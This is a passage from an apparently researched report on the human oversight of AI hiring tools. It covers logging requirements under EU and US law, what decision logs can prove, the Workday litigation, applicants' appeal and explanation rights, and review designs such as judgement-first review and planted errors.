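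Even a clear contradiction may not tell the recruiter whether to interview the candidate. In the payroll example, finding the missing five years shows only that the score is wrong. If the tool lets the recruiter correct the entry and recalculate, the new score is above the cut-off, so the decision is simple. Otherwise, the recruiter has to judge the candidate themselves, and needs to know the job well enough to do it.

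Explanations like these would help reviewers most with parsing errors and invented facts, and much less with badly chosen criteria or discrimination, where every reason on the screen may be true.

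## What logs record and what they can prove

The result is the same whether a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading the CV and checking it against the tool's explanation or clicks "reject" without looking. An employer can tell the two apart later only if the software kept a log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what the tool and its users did. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam largely because it lacked such evidence.

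### What employers have to keep, and for how long

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk tools to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify situations in which the tool may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the tool after selling it, and help the employer monitor it in use.

The article lists what the logs of remote biometric identification systems must show, including when each use started and ended and who verified the result, but it has no such list for hiring tools. A hiring tool that logged every score and nothing about the recruiter might therefore comply. A regulator could reasonably object that employers can't monitor a tool without knowing how often their recruiters override it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

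Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on employers. Each article covers only the logs that the provider or employer controls. Many screening tools run on the provider's servers, so an employer whose contract gives it no access to the logs may have very little to keep. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

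American rules set longer retention periods. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. These records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs, while the records required of developers do include both. Neither list includes a record of whether anyone opened the application. Yet when a rejected applicant asks for human review, the same law requires a reviewer who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

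In October 2026 Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to close this gap. In a comment on the draft rules, which Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises, Thornhill proposed records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. Colorado employers already have one reason to keep such records, because they can use them to rebut the presumption that a score mattered.

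Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep these records for four years: applications, selection criteria and the data that an automated decision system uses or produces. These regulations are separate from the privacy rules that define human involvement. The retention requirement covers the CV, the score and the rank, but it is much less clear that it covers how long a recruiter spent looking at the screen.

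### Standards for AI logging

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised, regulators presume that its tool meets the requirements the standard covers. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025, and European standards bodies planned to adopt it.

Under an older standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, organisations should decide when their AI systems keep event logs, which should be at least while a system is in use. The standard covers AI management in general and doesn't list fields to log for hiring. A logging standard that has to suit both medical scanners and CV screening probably won't specify whether a tool must record that a recruiter opened a CV.

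In a sample question on Article 12 that is closer to hiring, Punzi and colleagues ask which outputs or patterns a provider treats as signs of risk, such as the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds or an unexpected shift in the rankings. As evidence, they suggest logs of inputs, outputs and metadata, along with automatic alerts when a fairness measure crosses a safety threshold. A provider could use such logs to discover that its tool gives non-native speakers low scores, but not to find out whether recruiters noticed.

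### A sample record of one decision

The payroll applicant who fell below the cut-off because the parser missed a job is a useful test case. If the recruiter reads each CV before seeing the score, a full record might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers | Does the law clearly require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and criteria version | Parser 4.2, payroll criteria 3 | Did everyone face the same test? | Not for employers; Colorado suggests it, and requires it of developers |
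| Input | Original CV, and a parsed profile with 3 years of experience | Did the tool read the CV correctly? | Yes in California |
| Score and cut-off | 46, cut-off 60 | What did the tool recommend? | Yes in California |
| Rank | 104th of 200 | Was anyone likely to reach this applicant? | Yes in California, if the tool produced it |
| Explanation shown | "Only three years of experience" | What reason did the recruiter see? | Probably in California, if the tool produced it |
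| CV opened | 10:42:07 | Could the recruiter have noticed the mistake? | No |
| Time spent | 1 minute 55 seconds | Was there time to read it? | No |
| Judgement before the score | "Interview", 10:44:02 | Did the recruiter form their own view? | No |
| Score shown | 10:44:10 | Did that view really come first? | No |
| Final decision | Interview, 10:46:30, recruiter 7 | Who decided, and what? | The decision, yes in California; the exact time, no |
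| Reason for departing from the tool | "CV shows eight years; parser missed one job" | Was the override justified? | No |

The law most clearly requires log fields that describe the tool. Fields that show whether a person did any work are mostly optional, but an employer needs them to argue that a person made the decision.

Some log fields are useful only in pairs, such as the parsed profile and the original CV. Similarly, a recruiter's early judgement proves little without a record of when the score appeared, since the recruiter could have entered the judgement after seeing the score.

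The version field should also identify any language model the provider bought from another company. Punzi and colleagues point out that updating such a model can make scores inconsistent. If the model changed on Wednesday, identical applications scored on Tuesday and Thursday may have different scores, and nobody could explain why without knowing which version scored each one.

For most applicants in a large pool, the lower half of this record would be blank, and those blanks are good evidence. If the log reliably records every opened CV and shows no opening for a rejected applicant, the recruiter didn't read that CV in the system. A record that a CV was open for two minutes is weaker evidence that the recruiter read it, because they may have been on the phone.

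### What a 98% agreement rate means

Suppose the log shows that recruiters accepted 98% of a tool's recommendations. Here are two invented employers with that figure.

| | Excellent tool, careful recruiters | Poor tool, careless recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that fixed an error | 20 | 4 |
| Agreement rate in the log | 98% | 98% |
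| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 212 |

The careless recruiters pick their 20 overrides at random, so they fix four errors, leave 196 and add 16 new ones. No analysis of the agreement rate can distinguish the two employers, because the log doesn't show which decisions were correct. Somebody has to work that out independently for at least some of the cases.

A fairly small sample can expose the bad employer. If someone re-examines 30 of its decisions chosen at random, the chance of finding no errors is about (1 − 0.212)³⁰, or less than one in 1,000.

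It takes more work to show that an error rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, finding no errors in 300 cases puts the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Finding one error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%. At two minutes per CV, re-examining 300 applications takes ten hours, which isn't much for an employer that receives thousands.

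A limit of 1% still allows for errors affecting up to 100 of 10,000 applicants. It also applies only to the applicants the employer sampled from. If all 300 cases came from the shortlist, the employer can't use them to estimate the error rate for people below the cut-off. If only 30 of the 300 applicants belonged to a particular ethnic group, the error rate for that group could still be almost 10%. If the provider then updates the tool, the employer has to repeat the check.

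The calculation also assumes that the person re-examining the cases finds every error. If they find only 70%, the limit for 300 clean cases rises to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.7), or about 1.4%. That person shouldn't see the tool's score or the first recruiter's decision, since either could influence them. Reviewers also need a definition of "error". Good recruiters may disagree about whom to interview, so the most reliable checks are of facts, such as whether the parser dropped a job or the tool misapplied a criterion.

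A low rate of wrong decisions still doesn't reveal the recruiters' hit rate. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, 300 random cases contain only about six wrong recommendations. Even if the recruiters caught all six, their true hit rate could be as low as 61%, because someone with that hit rate would catch all six about 5% of the time. Finding enough wrong recommendations among ordinary cases takes thousands of checks, which is one reason to plant known errors instead.

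### The 1:50 a.m. rejection

Timestamps can raise suspicion even when nobody outside a company has seen its logs. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin (2024) recounted, as one example, Mobley's claim that he applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The law firm Seyfarth quotes the order as giving the rejection time as 1:50 a.m.

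Lin let the main discrimination claims continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she reasoned that "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions" helped make it plausible that Workday's algorithms were rejecting Mobley automatically. She also relied on his allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data. Plausibility is a low standard that decides only whether a case may go ahead.

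A rejection sent 55 minutes after an application, in the middle of the night, has several possible explanations. It could have been triggered by an AI score, or by a knockout question that the employer wrote, with no AI involved. A recruiter in Manila could also have read the application during the afternoon there. The log could distinguish between these explanations if it showed whether a score existed, whether anyone opened the CV, and whether a rule or a named user changed the application's status.

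Slow rejections are also inconclusive. An employer can set its software to reject people at once and send the emails the next morning, so a delayed email doesn't show that a person was involved.

Timestamps are more useful in bulk. If one user rejects 240 applicants in 12 minutes, that averages three seconds each, too little time to read a CV. But the recruiter may have read the CVs earlier and entered the rejections together. Records of when the CVs were open would show which happened. Interview lengths in Poland's job centres were similarly revealing.

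### What the Workday plaintiffs have to prove

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let people aged 40 and over join Mobley's age discrimination claim if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score".

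Workday argued that its system couldn't reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. The judge replied that the plaintiff's claim covered more than automatic rejection, because it concerned whether the AI played a part in the decision. A "low" grade could affect a decision that a recruiter makes personally.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Members must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that "there is no evidence" of this for the great majority. It also opposes the plaintiffs' request to bring wider claims, which it says could cover millions of applicants. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. She has let claims under California law continue because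 Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's argument about missing evidence shows why logs matter to applicants. Someone who gets a rejection email can't tell whether a tool graded them "low", the software couldn't score them, or the employer had switched the feature off. A single log entry would show which of these happened. In a tentative plan from August 2025, the judge had the parties seek this information from Workday's customers and left the plaintiffs with the burden of proof when the court makes its final decision on the group.

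Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This makes it harder to infer that an AI tool caused any single rejection. It doesn't show that the tools had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A useful comparison would measure how often similar people reached an interview with and without the feature.

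Even perfect logs might not be enough to prove bias. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties have obtained contains no ages. A log can show that the tool graded one applicant "low" and another "strong", but an age claim also requires their ages. An employer that wants to check its tool for bias has to be able to link the log to data such as age, with suitable protection for that data.

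The case also shows that six months of records would be of little use in a dispute like this. In the US, a company must normally preserve relevant records once someone sues it. Mobley sued in February 2023, so if Workday had kept only the previous six months of records, almost two years of the period since September 2020 would already have been missing. A three-year rule would have covered the whole period.

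### Whether being recorded makes reviewers more careful

Employers might hope that recruiters will check more carefully if they know the software is recording them. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the best-known relevant experiment. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes gave bad advice or failed to point out a problem. Some knew they would have to justify their performance afterwards.

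The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when a recruiter overlooks a good candidate the tool never recommended. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's advice even though better information contradicts it, as when a recruiter accepts the tool's advice to reject someone as inexperienced although the CV shows eight years of experience.

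People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these mistakes. That supports telling recruiters that someone will ask them about their decisions, but it also suggests choosing carefully what to hold them accountable for. A recruiter accountable only for the number of applications processed per hour could become more willing to accept whatever the tool recommends.

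The experiment is old, its participants were students, and flying a simulated aircraft isn't much like reading CVs. It also tested a stronger form of accountability than logging, because the participants expected to explain themselves to a person, whereas a recruiter may rightly suspect that nobody will read the log. No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of logging on how often reviewers catch a tool's errors.

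Logging may not always have a good effect. In Polish job centres, the software's warning that it registered every change may have discouraged counsellors from correcting profiles, though nobody can separate the warning's effect from that of the counsellors' short interviews. A fairer log would record when reviewers agree with the tool as well as when they disagree, and the employer would question them about a sample of both kinds of decision.

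### The recruiters' own privacy

A log detailed enough to show whether a recruiter reviewed the candidates is also a detailed record of the recruiter's working day, including when they started, how long they spent on each candidate and how often they disagreed with the software. Under the GDPR this is the recruiter's personal data, so the employer has to tell them about it, have a legitimate purpose for collecting it and collect no more than that purpose requires.

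If managers use the log to rank recruiters by speed, recruiters will hurry and their oversight will get worse. If the employer buys AI software to evaluate recruiters from their logs, that software could itself count as high-risk under the AI Act.

An employer can avoid much of this by giving access to a small audit team outside the recruiters' line of management, replacing names with codes, and reporting results by team unless a particular case needs investigation. Auditors can still notice when one person rejects 240 applicants in 12 minutes.

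Applicants also have a privacy interest because a full record contains their CVs. Keeping every rejected CV for four years makes a later discrimination claim easier to prove, but also makes a data breach more damaging. An employer can reduce that harm by storing the CVs separately from the log and letting fewer people open them. It can't delete them, because the parsing error in the payroll example would then be impossible to find.

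### Clicking for the record

Once recruiters know which actions count as evidence of review, they can perform those actions without reviewing anyone. If the employer expects each CV to stay open for at least a minute, a recruiter can open ten in separate tabs and leave them unread. The log will look the same as if the recruiter had read all ten. Recording scrolling or mouse movements would make this slightly harder, but it would also make the monitoring much more intrusive.

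Written reasons are better evidence than recorded times if they contain a fact that an auditor can check. An auditor can check "CV shows eight years; parser missed one job" against the CV, but "considered all relevant information" would fit any applicant. But a language model can now write a specific, accurate reason in seconds, so even a detailed note doesn't prove that the recruiter read the CV before deciding.

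Honest reasons can also create legal risk for the employer. A recruiter who writes that the parser missed a job has created evidence that the tool is faulty, and an applicant's lawyer may later ask how many similar cases the employer ignored. A cautious legal department might prefer a drop-down menu with options such as "other experience", which would reduce that risk but make the log much less useful for fixing the parser.

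Re-examining random cases is harder to game than any of these log fields, because the recruiter doesn't know which decisions someone will check and extra clicks don't change whether a decision was right.

### New York City's unread records

Records matter only if someone reads them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

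The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers the tool's output and doesn't measure whether recruiters corrected any of it. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, so an employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions may conclude it has nothing to publish.

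New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants can't complain about a missing audit unless they know the employer used a tool. The gap between one case and 17 is harder to excuse, because the department had already chosen and reviewed the companies. The logs that the AI Act requires will be even less visible than New York's audit summaries, because employers don't have to publish them and a national authority will normally see them only if it asks.

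## Explanations and appeals for rejected candidates

The payroll candidate knows they have eight years of experience, but a recruiter has to learn that from the CV, and may never open the CV of someone the tool ranked low. If the employer tells rejected applicants what the tool recorded about them, they can quickly spot a parsing error, whatever their rank.

Appeals can reveal only wrongful rejections, because candidates don't appeal mistakes that got them an interview. This suits hiring fairly well, since employers rarely discover wrongful rejections themselves.

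Applicants don't know how other people scored, so they are even less able than recruiters to notice bias against a group. They also can't contest the reason for a rejection if nobody tells them what it was.

### What applicants in Europe can ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants probably can't use this right until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't require anyone to reconsider the rejection.

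The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

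That kind of explanation can still hide a mistake. If an employer told the payroll candidate that 3.5 more years of experience would have been enough, the candidate might conclude that the employer wanted someone with eleven and a half years. The candidate would notice the error if the employer instead said, "We recorded three years, and six and a half would have been enough."

The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold this information as a trade secret. A company that makes that claim must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. However, few people will go to court over one job application.

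An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will probably say that the GDPR right doesn't apply. Article 86 is more useful here because it also covers decisions people make based on a tool's output. But an applicant could use it to discover the parsing error and still have no right to a fresh decision. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, though a correction wouldn't by itself reopen the vacancy.

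Spain's newer disclosure rule, Royal Decree 723/2026, has been in force since 5 October. Employers must tell each employee in writing about automated systems that help decide matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, and explain the criteria and operating rules. New employees must get this information before they start. Existing employees can request it, and the employer has 30 working days to answer, according to Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*.

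The decree could help an employee who keeps getting bad shifts, but it creates no duties to rejected applicants. It also concerns how a system works in general, so an employee could learn that punctuality counts without learning that the software has wrongly recorded them as late. Separately, Rijo reports that Spain's data protection agency told one company that an AI tool for screening applications needs risk checks and real human review before the company switches it on.

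### California's access right

From January 2027, applicants covered by California's privacy rules can ask what the tool was for, how it processed their information and what output it produced about them. The employer must also tell them the outcome, how it used the output and how it will use it in future decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The payroll candidate should be able to find the mistake from this information if the employer includes the recorded three years.

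Getting a mistake fixed may be harder than finding it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California exempts employers using some hiring tools from having to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but not from having to provide access. An applicant could therefore be entitled to see the score but not to have a person reconsider it. California's privacy law contains a general right to correct data, but the new rules don't mention it in connection with automated decisions.

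### Colorado's sequence, step by step

Colorado goes further, but a court order has suspended enforcement. Candidates have rights there when a tool influenced their rejection, and the state presumes it did if the employer looked at the score. Staney reports the deadlines set by the rules adopted on 19 November. The table compares them with those in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*.

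| Step | Adopted rules | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employer tells the applicant what role the tool played | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Employer answers a request for more information | Within 15 days | Immediately by web link or phone; ten business days by post or email |
| Employer confirms a request for human review | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Employer finishes the review | Within 45 days | Within 45 days |
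| AI assists the reviewer | Not allowed | Not allowed |

According to Crenshaw, the 15-day deadline in the October draft applied only to listing the third parties that held relevant data the employer didn't have.

The August draft shows how the steps were meant to work, though the department revised it before adoption and some details may have changed. Under the draft, employers had to state the main reasons for a rejection "with specificity". Citing internal policy was too vague, but citing the applicant's "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. An employer could therefore meet the standard by telling the payroll candidate that the reason was length of experience, without revealing that the tool had recorded three years.

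In a comment on the October draft, summarised in Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons like "four recorded months of relevant experience against a twelve-month criterion". An applicant given that reason can dispute the four months or argue that requiring twelve is unreasonable.

Under the August draft, the payroll candidate could find the missing number by requesting their data, which included everything the tool had used about them, plus their score and rank. They would see "3 years" and a score of 46. They could correct the years but not the score, because Colorado's right to correction excludes scores, predictions and opinions. That exclusion hardly matters here, because the draft entitled people to a new decision based on the corrected data, and the new score would be 66, above the cut-off.

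The exclusion matters more when an applicant's data is correct but the score is unreliable, as when Talenteria gave identical CVs different scores. Those applicants would have nothing to correct and would need a human review.

The reviewer must have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, limitations and main factors, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. It also required a record of the reviewer's identity, the times, the evidence and the reasons, which is the kind of record most employers don't keep for the original rejection.

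Barring AI assistance is sensible, but it doesn't hide the original score from the reviewer, who may still be influenced by it. The review can also be shallow. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was too low, and need not look further. A reviewer could treat a badly written knockout question the same way. The draft expected a fuller review if the tool might have considered the wrong factors, so the depth of the review could depend on how well the applicant words the request.

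Employers have to offer human review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Under the draft, the employer had to prove that a review wasn't commercially reasonable, taking into account the harm, the cost and the employer's size. The draft presumed that review was reasonable only for severe and irreversible denials of a basic human need. Its examples involved housing, and a single rejected job application probably wouldn't qualify.

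An employer that used all the time allowed could take 90 days (30 + 15 + 45) between the rejection and the result of the review, not counting any time the applicant took to respond. By then, someone else would often have the job. Under the August draft, employers were to suspend the outcome during a review "where possible", but few would want to keep a vacancy open that long.

### The suit against Eightfold

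Some applicants are seeking similar rights under a much older law, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which was written with credit files and background checks in mind. They have sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers, arguing that its assessments are consumer reports. Under the Act, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy, and they can dispute mistakes with the company that produced it.

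This timing would be better than Colorado's because the applicant would see the report before the employer made its final decision. The obvious objection is that a score calculated from an applicant's own CV is part of the employer's assessment, not a report from an outside agency.

Colorado's August draft touched on the same federal act. In one example, an employer's tool uses information from a consumer report to choose ten of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 receive notices under the act. The consumer report in that example is an input to the tool, whereas the Eightfold plaintiffs make the bolder claim that the tool's own output is a consumer report.

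### What job seekers value

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what applicants could do about it. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

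| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a human decides | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, a human decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People didn't value appeals more when a system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. If they wanted appeals only to fix mistakes, they should have, because there are three times as many mistakes to fix at the higher rate. The researchers could rule out a change of more than three points for the appeal and the opt-out, and of more than five points, the limit they had set in advance, for the bias audit.

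Human involvement was the exception, with an advantage that was about the same at error rates of 10% and 20% (28.5 and 28.9 points) and fell to 23.9 points at 30%. The error-fixing theory predicts the opposite, although the change was not significant under another standard statistical model.

Wang and colleagues think people may value these procedures partly as a sign of respect. But participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in such an error-prone system, or assumed that a company offering appeals made fewer errors than its stated rate implied. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort.

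Participants preferred a human who considers everyone, and so can accept someone the AI would have rejected, over one who sees only the people the AI lets through. But they preferred it by only three points, and the gap didn't grow with the error rate. This is slightly worrying for anyone who hopes appeals will catch errors, because an employer could probably win applicants' approval with an appeal process that rarely corrects anything.

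### How many mistakes appeals could correct

There appear to be no published figures on how many rejected job applicants ask for a review of an AI-assisted decision, or on how many of those reviews change the decision.

In the earlier example, the tool wrongly leaves 15 good candidates out of 1,000 applicants off a shortlist of 50. Suppose applicants get only vague reasons, and 10% of the 950 rejected applicants appeal, whether or not the tool was wrong about them. The employer receives 95 appeals, of which one or two come from the 15 good candidates. If each review takes half an hour and reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, they need about 48 hours to correct an average of 1.2 mistakes.

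Now suppose the employer tells applicants exactly what the tool recorded, so that 60% of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal but only 5% of the others do. The employer then spends about 28 hours reviewing about 56 appeals and corrects about seven mistakes. The time spent on each correction falls from about 40 hours to four.

Many real applicants may not appeal, because they have found another job or don't want to argue with a company they might apply to again, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the tool is accurate. Confident people with good English may appeal more often than others, in which case appeals would correct mistakes unevenly. A high success rate among appeals wouldn't reveal the tool's overall error rate. In the second version of the example, about 13% of appeals succeed, although the tool was wrong about only 1.6% of the people it rejected.

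### Secrecy and cost

Crenshaw objected to giving people their scores, arguing that scores often come from proprietary models and could be used to work out how a model operates. He wanted employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. A determined person with many scores might learn something about a model, and applicants who know the cut-off can tailor their next CV to it. But a category such as "work history" would be useless to the payroll candidate, who needs to see the tool's record of their own career, which is hardly the provider's secret. The August draft let employers withhold trade secrets if they told the applicant they were doing so.

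Colorado's draft rules treated an employer as breaking the law if it couldn't accurately explain the main reasons for a tool's influence on a rejection. This requirement is stricter than Article 13 of the EU AI Act, and it would be hard to meet with a language model whose written reasons leave out what drove the score. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned that employers may need explanations of individual decisions that their vendors don't currently provide.

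Costs will vary widely. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no cost estimate, and that large employers might be unable to trace every source behind a data broker's file. Employers whose tool reads only CVs would avoid most of the tracing problem, because nearly all the data comes from the applicant. Their main expense would be paying trained people to review appeals, and giving clear reasons in the first letter could save many hours of review.

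## Changes to the review process that catch more errors

An appeal corrects a mistake after the applicant is rejected. Employers can also change how recruiters review applications so that they catch more mistakes before sending rejections. Researchers have tested hardly any of these changes on recruiters, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as finding a letter on a screen or identifying the carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal.

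### Deciding before seeing the score

In a judgement-first review, the recruiter reads the CV, records "interview" or "reject", and only then opens the match score. They can still change their decision after seeing the score. The aim is to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number a person sees.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that push people to think when they make a decision. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

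| | AI shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs raised the hit rate from about 36% to 52%, although about half of the overrides replaced one wrong ingredient with another. Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, because participants did better on the meals the AI got wrong but lost nearly as much on the meals it got right. By a rough calculation from these averages, they found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals the AI got right when they saw its answer at once, and in about 67% when they had to think first.

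The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the benefit was clear only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Predicting violence resembles hiring more than finding the rice on a plate does, because the answer isn't visible in the material. Recording an opinion before seeing the tool's recommendation keeps the recommendation from influencing that opinion, but this helps only if the opinion was sound.

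The main drawback is that somebody has to read every CV. The law could make employers more willing to accept this. Under one of two options in Colorado's August draft, employers could use a judgement recorded before the score as evidence that the score had no influence, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). Under the other option, they would instead need evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information besides the score.

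*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two simpler changes, though it gives no test results for either. The first is to show a range instead of a single score. If Talenteria had displayed "5.5 to 7.2" for the Legal Officer in Privacy International's test, a recruiter would have seen that a cut-off of 6 fell inside the range. The second is to ask reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool. This would have removed the imbalance in Poland's job centres, where staff had to give a reason only when they disagreed.

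### Planting known errors

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb onto the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too much, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

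An employer could do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among real cases. It could add invented applicants whose parsed profiles leave out a job listed on the CV, then count how many of the resulting low scores recruiters override. If recruiters catch 30 out of 50, their catch rate for that kind of error is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Finding 50 errors that occurred on their own could take thousands of checks.

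Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A real T appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback to a set of 250 helped students find more of the real Ts, whether the practice displays were grouped in one block or scattered through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

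But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Recruiters who keep seeing planted parsing errors will probably get better at noticing parsing errors, but may be no quicker to question an irrelevant criterion. Becker and colleagues also concluded that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, which fits the earlier evidence that people demand more proof of an error when errors are rare.

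In that experiment, the planted cases increased the workload by a fifth. Planted cases also have to look genuine. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six projected images, but the flaws had only a small effect on detection. An invented CV would need a realistic work history, and the employer would have to remove it before anyone called the applicant.

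*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The paper is about people who supervise AI agents, but a tired recruiter has much the same problem. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results for performance reviews. Recruiters should at least know that their employer plants errors and what happens when they miss one.

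### Re-reading a sample of rejected applicants

Seeded errors test only the applications that recruiters open. To learn about the rest, the employer has someone read the original CVs of a random sample of rejected applicants. That person shouldn't see the scores, and the pile should include some shortlisted applicants so that the reader can't infer how the tool rated each applicant.

Checking a random sample finds few of the good candidates that a tool wrongly leaves out. In the earlier invented example, the tool left out 15 such candidates among 950, so a random sample of 100 would include only one or two of them.

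The sample is much more useful if it shows what caused an error. Suppose the parser scrambled one of those candidates' CVs because it had two columns. The employer can then find and reprocess every two-column CV in the pool, which might take an hour and help several more people. If a sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%.

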